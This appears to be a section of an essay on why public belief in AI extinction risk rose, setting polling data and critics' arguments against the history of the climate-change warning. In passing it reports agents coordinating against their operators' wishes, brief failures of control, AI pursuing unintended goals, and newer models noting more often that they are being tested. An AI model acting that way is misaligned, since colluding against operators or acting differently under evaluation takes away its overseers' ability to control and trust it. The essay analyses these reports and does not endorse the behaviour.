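In November 2025 El Louadi classed job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable dangers of AI, and self-improving machines and misaligned superintelligence as speculative ones, because nobody had observed any of the things these last two required. El Louadi argued that sixty years without such observations should make people more sceptical. El Louadi also argued that models' tendency to flatter users suggested too much deference to people rather than hostility.

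The argument from sixty years without incident is weak because for most of that time nobody had a machine capable of misbehaving in the relevant way. Years with capable machines count for more, but by the end of 2025 there had been only about three.

Part of El Louadi's case is also out of date. Agents have since coordinated with one another against their operators' wishes, and AI is now speeding up AI research. El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed lethal misalignment or a machine that improves itself without people. The extinction scenarios remain speculative in that their last steps are extrapolations. But the first steps of a speculative scenario can already have been observed, and a classification with only two levels can't show this.

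### What caused the rise

Three causes could have raised belief since 2022: the systems themselves, the fame of the people giving the new warnings, and the commercial interests of AI companies.

The new AI systems explain why experts changed their forecasts better than they explain belief in the danger. Researchers' median date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer between a survey taken just before ChatGPT's release and one taken a year after it, and Hinton cited measurable properties of the new models when he explained his own change of forecast. The surveys show no rise in belief in the danger before the end of 2023.

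Public concern did not closely track how capable the systems were. Pew's figure jumped by 14 points in the first eight months after ChatGPT became popular, then stayed almost level for three years while the models improved greatly. YouGov's fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. Perhaps people reacted to first seeing a capable machine and then got used to it.

The fame of the people giving warnings explains the level of concern no better, because concern did not rise after the year's most distinguished warnings. YouGov found 46 per cent concerned on 3 April 2023, before Hinton left Google and before the statement on extinction, and 43 per cent in November, after both. Famous names may still have contributed to the April result, since Elon Musk and other well-known people had signed the call for a pause in March.

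Critics such as El Louadi suspect that AI companies promote the fear because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and because rules written for a few large firms keep out small ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 per cent while raising money to build the technology. But public fear of extinction fell after investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023. Swoboda and colleagues suggest more simply that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. They also mention former OpenAI employees who complained that the company had used contracts to stop staff from warning regulators, which a firm that profited from fear would have little reason to do.

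Coxon anticipated the suspicion and wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". In the same post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon said that executives tone down their fears in public. This is one person's testimony, though Coxon had just given up a job at the company. The companies' leaders are in any case poor messengers, since 74 per cent of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in them.

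The timing of events in 2026 does not show whether any rise in belief came from the AI systems themselves or from the people warning about them. The July incidents, METR's findings in August and Coxon's resignation in September came within ten weeks, and the September polls followed all of them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) connects the public mood to warnings from industry figures, while Quinnipiac mentions warnings about rogue agents, which combine both causes. General pessimism about AI had risen before the summer. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025. In September the figure was 53 per cent, so the summer's events had not increased it.

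The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups could read about the same machines and incidents, so the evidence alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. The difference points clearly to a social cause. Political loyalty, which had no part in the doubts of 1960 or 1972, now affects belief in the warning about AI as it does belief in global warming.

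### How far the warning has come

Scientists confirmed the warning about carbon dioxide in three steps. The table compares these steps with the state of the takeover warning at the end of 2026.

| Step | Warming from carbon dioxide | Machine takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Absorption measured in 1859, warming calculated from 1896 | Pursuit of unintended goals observed; no way to calculate when control would fail |
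| Rising cause | Increase in the gas measured by 1960 | Increase in capability measured by many tests |
| Detected effect | Agreed in 2001 | Brief, local failures of control; no takeover |

The takeover warning has clearly reached the stage at which the cause it names, AI capability, is rising. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own was doubling every seven months. Anyone can follow this rise, as they can with Keeling's record of carbon dioxide. But nobody can convert task length into a probability of losing control, whereas a physicist can convert Keeling's numbers into watts per square metre and then into degrees.

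The mechanism is therefore only half established. Researchers have seen machines pursue goals their makers did not intend, as Tyndall saw gases absorb heat, but they have nothing like Arrhenius's calculation. Physicists understood how carbon dioxide warms the Earth before they knew the gas was increasing. Engineers, however, built capable machines before anyone understood what determines the machines' goals, although McCarthy had expected the understanding to come first.

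Callendar's mistake is a reason for caution about treating the July incidents as the detected effect. In 1938 he saw a real warming but wrongly attributed most of it to carbon dioxide. Climatologists needed to know how much temperature varies naturally before they could recognise a human influence. The equivalent baseline for AI is how often models do harm through confusion or poor instructions alone, and Summerfield and colleagues found that it was missing.

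Warming also differs from a takeover in a way that no baseline can remove, because it comes in small amounts. Scientists could detect it after about 0.6 °C and still have time to act, whereas a takeover may not have a mild early form. If small failures of control become more frequent or more serious as models improve, they could provide a similar early warning, and researchers could measure the trend by running the same tests on each new model. The UK AI Security Institute has begun this work. In its replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested.
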